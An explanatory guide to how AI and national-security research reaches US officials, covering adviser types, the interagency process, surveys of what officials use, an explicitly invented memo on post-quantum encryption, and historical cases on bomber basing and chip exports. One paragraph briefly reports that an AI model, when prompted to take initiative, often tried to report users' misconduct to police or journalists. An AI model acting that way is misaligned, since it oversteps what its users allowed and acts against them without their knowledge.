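# Policy advisers on AI and national security: how research reaches officials

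## Who gives governments expert advice on AI and security

A policy adviser turns research into options or judgements for an official who has to make a decision. In AI and national security, that decision may be which computer chips American firms can sell to China, or whether a government laboratory should test a new AI model before the public gets it. The advice usually concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some advisers work inside government, others work in universities, think tanks and companies, and a fair number have done both.

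### Why officials need the help

Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear weapons, and the early internet came out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But private companies developed frontier AI with private money, and most of the people who understand it in detail work for those companies.

Egan, Michaels and Withers describe "a public problem in private hands" in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They say the companies know how the models operate and where they are vulnerable, while the government has the duty to protect the country, the classified information, and the specialists in nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Neither side can judge a dangerous model alone. Since early 2024, for example, the AI developer Anthropic has worked with the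 National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US warhead stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks. Anthropic's staff can question the model themselves, but they need weapons specialists to tell them whether an answer would help anyone build a bomb.

Pay is part of the reason the government cannot simply hire the missing experts. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the government's model testers, listed a top salary of $164,000 a year for AI evaluation in its 2025 budget request. Egan and colleagues compare this with a job on OpenAI's evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000 a year, plus equity. One budget line and one job are weak evidence, but companies almost certainly pay more, because testing a frontier model takes the same skills they hire people for to build one.

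Officials also depend on what the companies choose to tell them, and openness can harm a company. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in other leading models whose developers had not disclosed it. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the findings might expose it to liability or regulation.

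CNAS's business is supplying expertise, so it had some interest in finding a shortage of it. Later events mostly support its finding. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which amounted to a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Officials thus took on decisions that need more technical judgement than before, while losing staff. The same article reported that the policy head of the national cyber director's office planned to leave. CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices. Politics may explain those departures as much as pay does.

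### Six kinds of adviser

RAND, a non-profit that began as a military research project just after the Second World War, runs several federally funded research and development centres. The government pays for these centres and outside organisations manage them. There were 44 such centres in November 2025. Their analysts have access that ordinary contractors normally lack to government facilities, personnel and data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and they can work on a problem for years. But the sponsoring department largely sets the questions, and analysts cannot show a sceptical public their best evidence if it is secret. Egan and colleagues want these centres to supplement the government's own expertise, not replace it.

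A university centre has more freedom to choose its subjects and publishes most of its findings. Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research-funding arm, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which within a few years became a familiar source of papers on AI and security. When Matheny left for the White House, a Georgetown dean told staff that those papers were shaping the policy dialogue, though deans often give such praise when a colleague leaves. Such a centre has no routine access to classified material, and its scholars are seldom present when officials make decisions.

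Independent think tanks such as CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) write to inform policy decisions. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the better ones publish long reports but also earn the trust of officials and congressional aides, so they can bring an idea to the right person when it is wanted. Think tanks have no formal power. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, judged that if they were measured by whether their policies were adopted, "most would probably fail most of the time". Readers also need to consider who funded the work when assessing it.

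Nobody outside an AI company knows its models as well as its own staff, so officials find its policy team hard to ignore. In mid-2026 the White House gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, a central part in deciding which models need special attention. OpenAI publicly argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, and pressed for the Commerce Department's testing centre to keep that work. There are respectable reasons for this view, but OpenAI also has a stake in who inspects its products, and officials cannot easily separate those reasons from the company's self-interest.

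The remaining two kinds of adviser work for the government. Civil servants stay when the presidency changes hands, know how rules work in practice and may hold security clearances, but they have to carry out the administration's policy even when they disagree with it. Political appointees, roughly 4,000 across an executive branch of about three million people, have the administration's confidence and can push decisions forward, but they usually leave with the president, and often sooner. Decisions on chip exports involve both groups. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the appointee in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. If the account is right, staff had less time to raise doubts about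 the applications, and Kessler had the authority to accept that in exchange for faster approvals.

### The offices that decide

Some American offices have legal powers over AI, such as refusing export licences. Others can only coordinate and persuade, though in the White House that may matter more than legal power. The table draws on the guides by Horizon and 80,000 Hours.

| Office | What it does on AI and security | Where its power stops |
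|---|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) | Coordinates departments and prepares the president's national security decisions | Issues no regulations; works through other departments |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president on science and technology; helps plan computing power for security agencies | Steers and convenes, with little money of its own |
| Commerce Department | Controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security; tests models through a centre founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 | Testing has relied on voluntary agreements with developers |
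| Defense Department (renamed the Department of War in 2025) | Buys and uses military AI; writes the rules for autonomy in weapons; houses the NSA | Congress sets its budget |
| Congressional committees | Write laws, shape budgets and question officials | Slow; few stand-alone bills pass |

The relevant committee depends on the subject. For chip exports, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June named the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and, less obviously, the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs.

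The people who advise on AI and security change faster than the formal structure they work in. Treasury had done little on AI until the spring of 2026, when a new Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed officials responsible for the banks and the department became one of the most active. By June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over the response. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the person who had kept the departments in order on AI for eight months. Wiles then left, and the White House's *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026) announced her successor on 6 November. The White House AI portfolio had meanwhile gone to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped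 as White House AI czar* (2026) reported in October. Seven weeks later Clayton was due to take on the cyber director's office as well, until the Senate confirmed a permanent head (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026).

### From working paper to decision memo

Departments rarely agree at the start, so they use the interagency process, a sequence of meetings and papers, to settle a position before it reaches the president or a cabinet member. President Trump set out the current administration's version of this process on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025).

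Suppose the government must decide whether Chinese firms may buy a new class of AI chip. Junior officials from the relevant departments meet in a working group and draft a paper on what the chip can do, who wants it and what the government could do about the sale. The paper goes to a Policy Coordination Committee, chaired by a member of the NSC staff, where officials of assistant secretary rank debate it and turn it into a set of options with an analysis of each. It then goes to the Deputies Committee, where the second-in-command of each department check that the analysis is sound and the paper is ready for a decision.

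Cabinet members then take up the matter in the Principals Committee, led by the national security adviser. They reach consensus only if every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains, and the secretary records the votes. A formal objection from one voting member sends the matter to the full NSC, which the president chairs. The director of national intelligence, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend without a vote, so they can inform the choice without taking a side. Clayton holds the AI portfolio but, under those rules, has no vote in the committee.

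If the president has to choose, the last paper is a decision memo, usually a few pages that state the question, set out the options and record which option each department prefers. The January 2025 memorandum requires the NSC staff to consider "a full range of views and options", assess the risks and costs of each, and accurately report disagreements among cabinet members. When the law gives a decision to a cabinet member, the principals can settle it among themselves without sending it to the president.

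*The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, an explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes options moving up the council's hierarchy and decisions moving down, at least in theory. An outside expert therefore has the best chance of adding an option while junior officials are still drafting. By the time the deputies meet, they mostly argue about options already on paper.

AI policy has often not followed the official hierarchy. When the White House prepared its June 2026 executive order on AI and security, the cyber director's office reportedly did much of the drafting and the NSC's cyber staff were not central to it, so an adviser who knew only the official hierarchy would have briefed the wrong people. David Sacks also reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version, although he had by then left his post as White House AI adviser for a seat on the president's science council.

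### Four roles, and one question about chips

Advisers with the same employer can give different kinds of advice. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles by how the expert treats the decision. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in what officials do with them. A science arbiter answers only the factual questions that an official asks. An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action. An honest broker of policy options sets out the range of options, explains what each would involve, and leaves the choice to the official.

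Pielke considered all four roles legitimate. He objected to experts who pose as arbiters while pushing a policy they prefer, which he called stealth advocacy. He also thought the right role depends on the dispute. If people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, as when everyone wants to survive an approaching tornado, an arbiter's answer nearly settles what to do. If people disagree about values, or the science is uncertain, more facts won't settle the decision, and the official needs either open advocates or a broker.

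Suppose a Commerce official asked an adviser in late 2025 whether to restrict sales of the H200 to China. A pure scientist could have sent only published work on, say, how a model's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it. An arbiter would have had to ask for a narrower question, such as how much faster the H200 trains a model than the best chip a Chinese firm can make, or how many H200s a frontier training run takes. An arbiter could answer those questions with error bars, but not the question of whether to restrict sales, because that also depends on how much American sales revenue is worth giving up to slow a rival's military.

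In January 2026, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, members and expert witnesses all warned that wider access to American chips could speed up China's military and AI ambitions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Supporters of the sales also had access to officials. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sits on the president's science council. An official who listened to both camps would have heard strong cases for selling and for not selling, but perhaps not much about the options in between.

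In January the administration chose a middle course. It allowed chip sales to China but limited them to half the number sold in the United States and claimed up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. A broker could have compared that package with a lower cap, a full ban, or unrestricted sales, and explained which facts each option depended on. An adviser who considered only whether to allow sales would have missed the question of remote access, since a Chinese firm can rent time on advanced chips over the internet without buying them. The Commerce Department did not move to block this until 16 November 2026. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the department's rule in *Commerce Rule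 Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and its chairman said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

Later events show how little an arbiter could have promised. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the export control law to publish the licence data (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Commerce had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which added that nobody yet knew how many had arrived. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals covered six months. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI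 Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) appeared the same week. The number that matters for security is how many chips are running in Chinese data centres, and a forecast of approvals would have been a poor guide to it.

Brokering has its own weakness, because someone has to choose which options to list. Leaving out the full ban, or listing it beside an absurd alternative, can steer an official as surely as open argument. Pielke thought a committee with mixed views was better suited to brokering than any one expert, and the NSC staff have a written duty to do a version of it. Most outside advisers will end up as advocates at least some of the time. Egan and colleagues are advocates in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which makes nine numbered recommendations and specifies the $59.2 million a year they want for the government's testing centre. They advocate under their own names, so an official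 can take their position into account when weighing the advice.

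## Finding the decision, the decision-maker and the right form of advice

An adviser in any of these roles needs a specific decision to advise on, such as whether a department should replace its encryption by 2027 or by 2032. A particular person can make that decision, and it will change how the department spends its money. If a paper only covers a subject, such as "AI and cyber security", an official can agree with all of it and do nothing.

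The adviser has to find out who will make the decision, when they must make it, and what they will read. A cabinet member with a meeting on Thursday may read one page, but the analyst who drafts that page might read a forty-page paper if it arrives three weeks earlier.

The date of a decision is often public. When President Trump gave Jay Clayton the AI portfolio in October 2026, a new White House task force got 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. If the 120 days began that weekend, the report is due around the end of January 2027. A research group with a finding on, say, model testing would need to reach the task force's staff by December, while they were still drafting. A study due in March would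 be too late for the report and would be better aimed at the budget request or bill that might follow. An adviser can't plan on a delay, although government deadlines do slip.

### Who ran AI policy in the White House in 2026

At the start of 2026, the obvious White House readers for a paper on frontier AI were David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures who had done much to design the administration's AI agenda. By June, Sacks had moved to the science council and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, was continuing their work, including pressing Congress to override state AI laws.

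Someone worried about a dangerous model might have needed to see an official other than Baasch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed the letter that put export controls on Anthropic. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its point of contact was Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing. One source told Axios that companies trusted Bessent as a "sober actor", which may be why Amazon went to him.

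The role of Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, is less clear. Axios wrote in June that she had not typically been involved in AI policy day to day, while The Information later called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" over a period that must have included June. Both accounts could be right if she managed the departments and left the technical detail to others. In that case a technical paper would have been of little use to her, but she might have welcomed a two-line account of what Treasury and the cyber director disagreed about.

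Clayton's appointment in October seemed to settle the matter. Trump put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Its other members included Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Three more changes followed within seventeen days in November. First, Miller replaced Wiles, who moved to the president's political operation, according to *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026). On Friday the 20th, Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had become acting national cyber director. Sean Cairncross was leaving the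 post, reportedly because Miller thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. A memo addressed to Davies as acting director that day would have been out of date by Monday, when the interim job went to Clayton instead and Davies had to wait for Senate confirmation.

In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), former officials complained that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team. A White House spokesperson replied that Trump had made cybersecurity a top national security priority. The critics were anonymous, but the dates of the leadership changes support their complaint about turnover, without showing that defences got worse.

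Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and will take over the committee chairs in January. Sabin expected James Lankford, a Republican senator, to become the senior minority member of the committee that questioned Trump's nominee to run CISA. Lankford wants CISA to help departments find weaknesses, install fixes and buy technology sensibly, so he is a likely reader for an adviser with evidence on any of the three.

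Advisers can plan for this turnover. Career staff usually outlast appointees and often control the draft, so they are the safer contacts. But they may also be new. In November, CISA had about 400 candidates in hiring or clearance and planned at least 600 more hires. A paper for such an office has to make sense to someone who missed every earlier meeting.

### What officials say they use

The most detailed evidence on senior security officials is old. It comes from *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013), which questioned people who had held national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. The two political scientists tried to contact 915 people, and 234 of them, about a quarter, completed the survey. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two presidents, had signed the invitation, which probably raised the response rate.

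Two-thirds of those who answered rated classified government reports as very important to their jobs, and 64% said the same of newspapers. Only 18% rated academic books and articles as very important, though another 56% called them somewhat important. Of those who used academic evidence, 71% said it gave them intellectual background and 12% said it applied directly to their work.

These officials preferred research about particular places and events. Of them, 66% found area studies very useful and 60% said the same of contemporary case studies, compared with 18% for quantitative analysis and 4% for formal models, which use equations to describe strategic behaviour. When asked for an example of useless research, one official answered, "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages." Only 15% rated the natural and computational sciences very useful to policymakers, compared with 70% for history.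 That is discouraging for anyone with a technical finding about AI, although the question grouped computing with biology and physics, and few of these officials are likely to have made decisions about AI.

Three-quarters of the officials did not reply, and those who did may like professors more than those who didn't. Avey and Desch also warned that the results do not prove mathematical methods are useless, since officials valued economics and opinion polling. They acknowledged that officials ten years later might think differently about the internet.

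For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) asked officials from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations to name up to three main sources of information on international affairs. Internet news did come first this time, at 48%, followed by printed newspapers at 43% and professional networks at 36%. Academic work was at 20%. These results aren't cleanly comparable with those of the earlier survey, which asked officials to rate each source for their job, because the later survey used a different question and did not list classified reports. The later survey also had a much lower response rate, about 8% (291 of 3,579 officials), and half of the respondents had worked on trade or development rather than security.

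The 2022 survey is more useful on what think tanks should do. Some 88% of officials wanted them to contribute through publications and 86% through public education. Media interviews and public advocacy each got 72%, while only a third approved of lobbying Congress or the executive branch. So most did not object to Pielke's issue advocate, provided the advocacy was public. But 29% of the officials had held a post at a think tank or private foundation, which may have made their answers more favorable. The list of possible contributions also left out private briefings. A question about university scholars did include "informal advisors" as an option, and 76% chose it.

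Surveys like these record what officials remember using, while experiments can test what changes their minds. But the two most useful experiments here studied education and local officials, who work under different pressures from security staff.

For *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) recruited officials through a non-profit that trains state and local education agency staff. Of 2,567 invited, 2,079 completed both rounds. They first predicted how much charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) would raise maths scores in an unnamed city. Nakajima then randomly assigned them to four groups. The first received no further information. The second saw fellow officials' forecast of a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, a common unit for comparing test scores. The third saw the researchers' estimate of 0.25, and the fourth saw that estimate with a short,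 plain explanation of the method. All four groups predicted the effect again immediately and six weeks later.

The research had a large and lasting effect on beliefs only among officials who got the explanation. Even so, after six weeks the average official gave the research a weight of nearly 20% and their own earlier view about 80%. Someone who first expected a gain of 0.05 would end up near 0.09 (0.2 × 0.25 plus 0.8 × 0.05), still far below the researchers' figure of 0.25. Nakajima measured beliefs about a hypothetical case, and different trials are needed to test whether evidence changes actual policy. But advisers should include a few sentences on method, because they take little effort to write.

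Officials may not discount weak evidence unless someone tells them to. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 American local officials saw pairs of invented programmes and said which they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable rather than unfavourable local politics raised the likelihood by 8.9 points. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group raised it by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials also judged the research behind large effects to be more reliable, even when the method was the same.

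The two experiments differ on how much sample size matters to officials. Nakajima's officials were 10.9 points more likely to choose a study of 2,000 students than one of 500, while in Spohn and colleagues' experiment, increasing the sample from 20 participants to 5,000 added just 3.2 points. Only Spohn and colleagues showed officials the studies' results, so perhaps officials care about the quality of a study until they see an impressive result. Only 0.7% of the officials Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

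Wording also affected support, with large effects gaining over 10 points more when described as percentage changes than as percentage-point changes or standard deviations. If a test finds that attacks succeed 2% of the time instead of 1%, an adviser can truthfully report that the rate doubled or that it rose by one percentage point. An honest adviser gives both figures and puts any doubt about the test in the same sentence.

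### Papers, briefings, hearings, exercises and events

Publication suits an adviser who doesn't yet know the decision-maker. Anyone can check a published paper, and staff can cite it without explaining whom they met. But most officials won't open it. In *All A-board*, Gillani, Beeferman and colleagues (2023) emailed about 4,320 American school board members with proposed new school boundaries that would reduce segregation. Nearly 40% opened the email, but only 2.5% clicked through to the maps. Press coverage brought more people to the maps than the emails did, though many may have been parents rather than board members. Emails did better when they tied the proposal to problems the boards already had, such as crowded schools. An adviser on AI could likewise open with the department's budget problem instead of the model.

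A private briefing lets the official ask questions, and the adviser may learn that the official faces a different decision from the one the adviser had prepared for. It can also cover classified evidence if the participants have the right clearances. But nobody outside the room can correct a mistake, and a company with a large Washington office will get more of these meetings than a university laboratory.

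Testimony to Congress goes on the public record, where opponents can find any errors and staff can quote the useful parts years later. The committee chooses the date, the subject and the witnesses, and members often invite people who already agree with them. Testimony is therefore better for supporting a bill already moving through Congress than for introducing a new option.

In an exercise, officials act out an invented crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model, and make decisions with the information they would have in a real one. This can show a department that two offices each expect the other to act, which papers rarely reveal. One official in the 2011 survey named the Naval War College's Global War Game series as an example of useful research. But exercises take hours or days of senior people's time, and whoever writes the scenario has much influence over what officials learn.

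Public events used to be an easy way for a newcomer to meet defence officials. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended its officials' participation in think tank and research events, days after withdrawing its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to lend its name and credibility to events that ran counter to the administration's values, and that its public affairs office would vet invitations. Researchers lost access to panels where officials had explained policy and taken questions. They also lost the conversations afterwards, which were probably more useful to an adviser because they could reveal what a mid-level official was working on.

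Aspen's organisers replied that their forum was non-partisan and their invitations still stood. Other critics argued that the department was cutting itself off from outside ideas and losing a chance to explain itself. The department is right that a speaker adds to the host's standing, and it has no obligation to speak at anyone's event. But officials who appear only before friendly audiences will hear fewer objections while there is still time to act on them. A ban on events also doesn't cover papers or private meetings, so it does the least harm to advisers who can already contact an official directly.

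### A one-page memo on encryption

In December 2026 many departments had a new decision to make. In a joint statement on the 5th, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch is unlikely to fix them. The companies said the findings did not affect the federal standards for post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

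OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, and they named no algorithm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) took their statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent, but noted that the companies still wanted everyone to move faster.

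The government's warnings on 2 December did not quite match. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief is a minor outlet, but it noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two either. Perhaps the NSA's notice concerned the most sensitive networks and the joint statement addressed everyone.

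The following memo is invented, as are the department and its systems, dates and costs. The facts about the cryptography were public by 6 December 2026.

> INVENTED EXAMPLE
>
> To: Deputy Secretary
> From: Adviser on technology policy
> Date: 7 December 2026
>
> **Decision:** Should we bring forward our move to post-quantum encryption, now due to finish in 2032? We need your answer by 18 December, when we close the 2027 spending plan.
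>
> **Recommendation:** We recommend option B, which moves the 40 systems that hold our most sensitive records by the end of 2027 and the rest by 2030.
>
> **What we know:** Anthropic and OpenAI have each found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption now in use. They believe the new federal standards are sound and plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. An opponent can copy our encrypted traffic today and read it once a method exists, so records that must stay secret for decades are the most exposed.
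>
> **Uncertainties:** We don't know which algorithms are weak, how much computing an attack needs, or whether anyone else has found the same thing. The NSA called the threat significant, but three agencies said in a statement the same day that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. We have asked for a classified briefing.
>
> **Option A** keeps the 2032 date. It costs nothing extra in 2027 but leaves sensitive records under the old encryption for up to five years longer than option B.
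>
> **Option B** moves the 40 systems first. It costs $60 million in 2027, and we would delay new office computers to pay for it.
>
> **Option C** moves everything by mid-2027, as the two companies plan to. It costs $210 million, and our engineers expect interruptions to benefit payments because suppliers have not finished testing.
>
> **Why B:** It protects the records that would do the most harm if an opponent read them. We have to do this work anyway because of quantum computers, so if the weaknesses prove minor, we will only have spent the money early.
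>
> **What would change this advice:** If the briefing shows that an attack on our payment systems is practical, we would recommend moving those systems at once and accepting the interruptions. If nothing we run is affected, we would recommend option A, except for records that must stay secret beyond 2032. If suppliers cannot deliver tested products by June, we will bring you a later date.

The decision and the recommendation come first because the deputy secretary may read no further. The memo includes option C as a serious alternative, not just to make B look moderate, because two well-informed companies chose something like it for themselves. The adviser describes the agencies' disagreement in two sentences without trying to resolve it. A longer version would estimate the probability of a practical attack before 2030, which would help the deputy secretary more than the word "significant"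 does.

The adviser's case is weakest where it depends on the companies. They are best placed to know what they found, but their methods are secret, so few people outside the companies and the government can check their view that the new standards are safe. "No immediate threat to the public" may also do little to reassure a department whose files must stay secret for thirty years. Option B still looks fairly sound despite both doubts, because the department would have to replace the old encryption anyway. The cost estimates could be a bigger problem, since large organisations often don't know everywhere they use encryption, and the 40 systems could turn out to be 70.

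Before sending the memo, the adviser should call the national cyber director's office, which Clayton was running that week, and ask whether it is about to set a date for the whole government. If so, the deputy secretary has much less to decide. The department's chief information officer needs a longer document that lists each system and its supplier and gives the basis for the costs. The deputy secretary will probably never open it, but may well ask the chief information officer whether the $60 million is right.

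## Three cases of research that reached policy

Advisers may never learn what their memos changed, because officials seldom record whose paper they had in mind when they made a decision. Three cases are better documented than most: RAND's study of bomber bases in the early 1950s, the limits on chip exports to China that the United States imposed in October 2022, and President Biden's October 2023 order requiring AI developers to report their largest training runs. An outsider can trace the research most of the way to each decision. Evidence for the last step usually comes from someone who took part or someone who disliked the result.

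### Where to base the bombers

The US Air Force of the early 1950s planned to fight a nuclear war mainly from bases abroad. In peacetime its Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the nuclear bombers, would keep most of them at 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the medium bombers would fly to a network of about 70 bases overseas and attack the Soviet Union from there. They had to move because their range was too short to attack from the United States and return. The B-47, which made up most of the force, could strike a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return, but the American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland.

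In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the headquarters staff of the Air Force, sent RAND questions that led to a study of how this force would perform under nuclear attack, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). A small team under Albert Wohlstetter did the work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) considered four distances together: from a base to its targets, to good entry points into Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places Soviet forces could attack it from. A bomber that must fly farther without refuelling costs more, and the cost climbs faster as the distance grows. A base near its targets therefore saves fuel and money, but Soviet bombers can reach it easily. Arctic bases, an extreme example, offered a good route to targets in northern Russia, but building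 one could cost five times as much as elsewhere, and it was more exposed and harder to repair after an attack.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four ways of operating the bombers between 1956 and 1961: from bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refueling by tanker aircraft, and from the United States with brief refueling stops overseas. They judged each system by how much destruction the bombers could still inflict if the Soviets attacked SAC while it was carrying out its mission.

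They expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground under a plan like the existing one. Better defences would help the overseas bases, but less and less as the Soviets committed more and better weapons. Relying on tankers alone was much safer but so expensive that total striking power would have fallen drastically. They judged refuelling on the ground overseas to be best, because each bomber would spend so little time at the foreign base that an attacker would usually find few aircraft there. Bombers at home would still need more radar warning and faster evacuation.

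The recommendation was also fairly easy to accept. The sites the Air Force had already planned abroad covered most of the regions a refuelling system needed. Given the negotiations and construction already completed, the team thought the new system would be more feasible to complete than the old one.

The Air Force heard the findings well before it received the full report. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the study. RAND finished the first phase in 1953, summarised it in a special staff report, and briefed the Air Staff and various commands extensively. J. C. De Haven helped Wohlstetter present the work, as did R. L. Belzer, who had led a separate team that confirmed the findings about bases in the United States. By 1 September 1953 an Air Staff committee had written its own analysis of the study, seven months before the detailed report came out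 in April 1954.

What the Air Force adopted is harder to establish. By the time of the full report, it had accepted the refuelling-base idea for some medium bomber wings, and Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the official programme was moving closer to the one they preferred. But they didn't take credit for the changes, which they linked to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, something the Air Force could see for itself. They also noted that heavy bombers were already due to use overseas bases in a similar way. The briefings may have caused the change, hastened it, or given officers an argument for something they already wanted. RAND wrote both reports and the Air Force paid for them, so they are good evidence of what the team found but weaker evidence that the findings changed the plan.

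In 1956 RAND still thought the bombers were in serious danger. It concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent the United States from launching a sizeable counterattack. The radar network had large holes, and SAC reacted too slowly to get its aircraft away. RAND recommended some fifty measures that would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and it wanted the government to commit just under $60 million of that at once. The Air Force had plans for most of these kinds of measure, "but not enough in any of them". These shortfalls don't show that the Air Force had ignored the earlier advice, because the first phase had concentrated on overseas bases, which were then the weakest point, while the 1956 report gave more attention to bases at home and to missiles.

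Some officers had reason to feel safer than RAND thought they were, because in high-level war games the Soviet attack generally devastated the United States but never stopped SAC from striking back. RAND objected that the designers had fixed the amount of warning in advance, when a real enemy would try to reduce it. Others doubted that the Soviets would take such a gamble. RAND replied with the minutes of a US Army staff conference on 26 November 1941, eleven days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The minutes recorded the view that a Japanese attack was improbable because it would be too dangerous for Japan.

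RAND had some interest in finding another problem, since the Air Force paid for its studies. It cited six studies of SAC's vulnerability to show that others shared its concern. Three were its own, and the other three came from within the Air Force, including the Air Staff committee's analysis of RAND's work.

Wohlstetter also knew that the original answer would become outdated. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a long-range missile that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviets might have such a weapon by the end of the decade.

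### Chip exports to China

Only a few countries can make the most advanced computer chips, or the machines that make them, and most of those countries are American allies or partners. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a brief published that January for Georgetown's CSET, listed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips among the aims of American policy. Another CSET report found that the Chinese military relied for its AI chips on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

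These findings mattered because export controls work only if the buyer has no good substitute. If Chinese factories could have made equivalent chips, a ban would have cost American firms their sales and changed little in China. CSET's researchers also argued for policies. Emily Weinstein, a research fellow there, proposed a new export control regime in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China.

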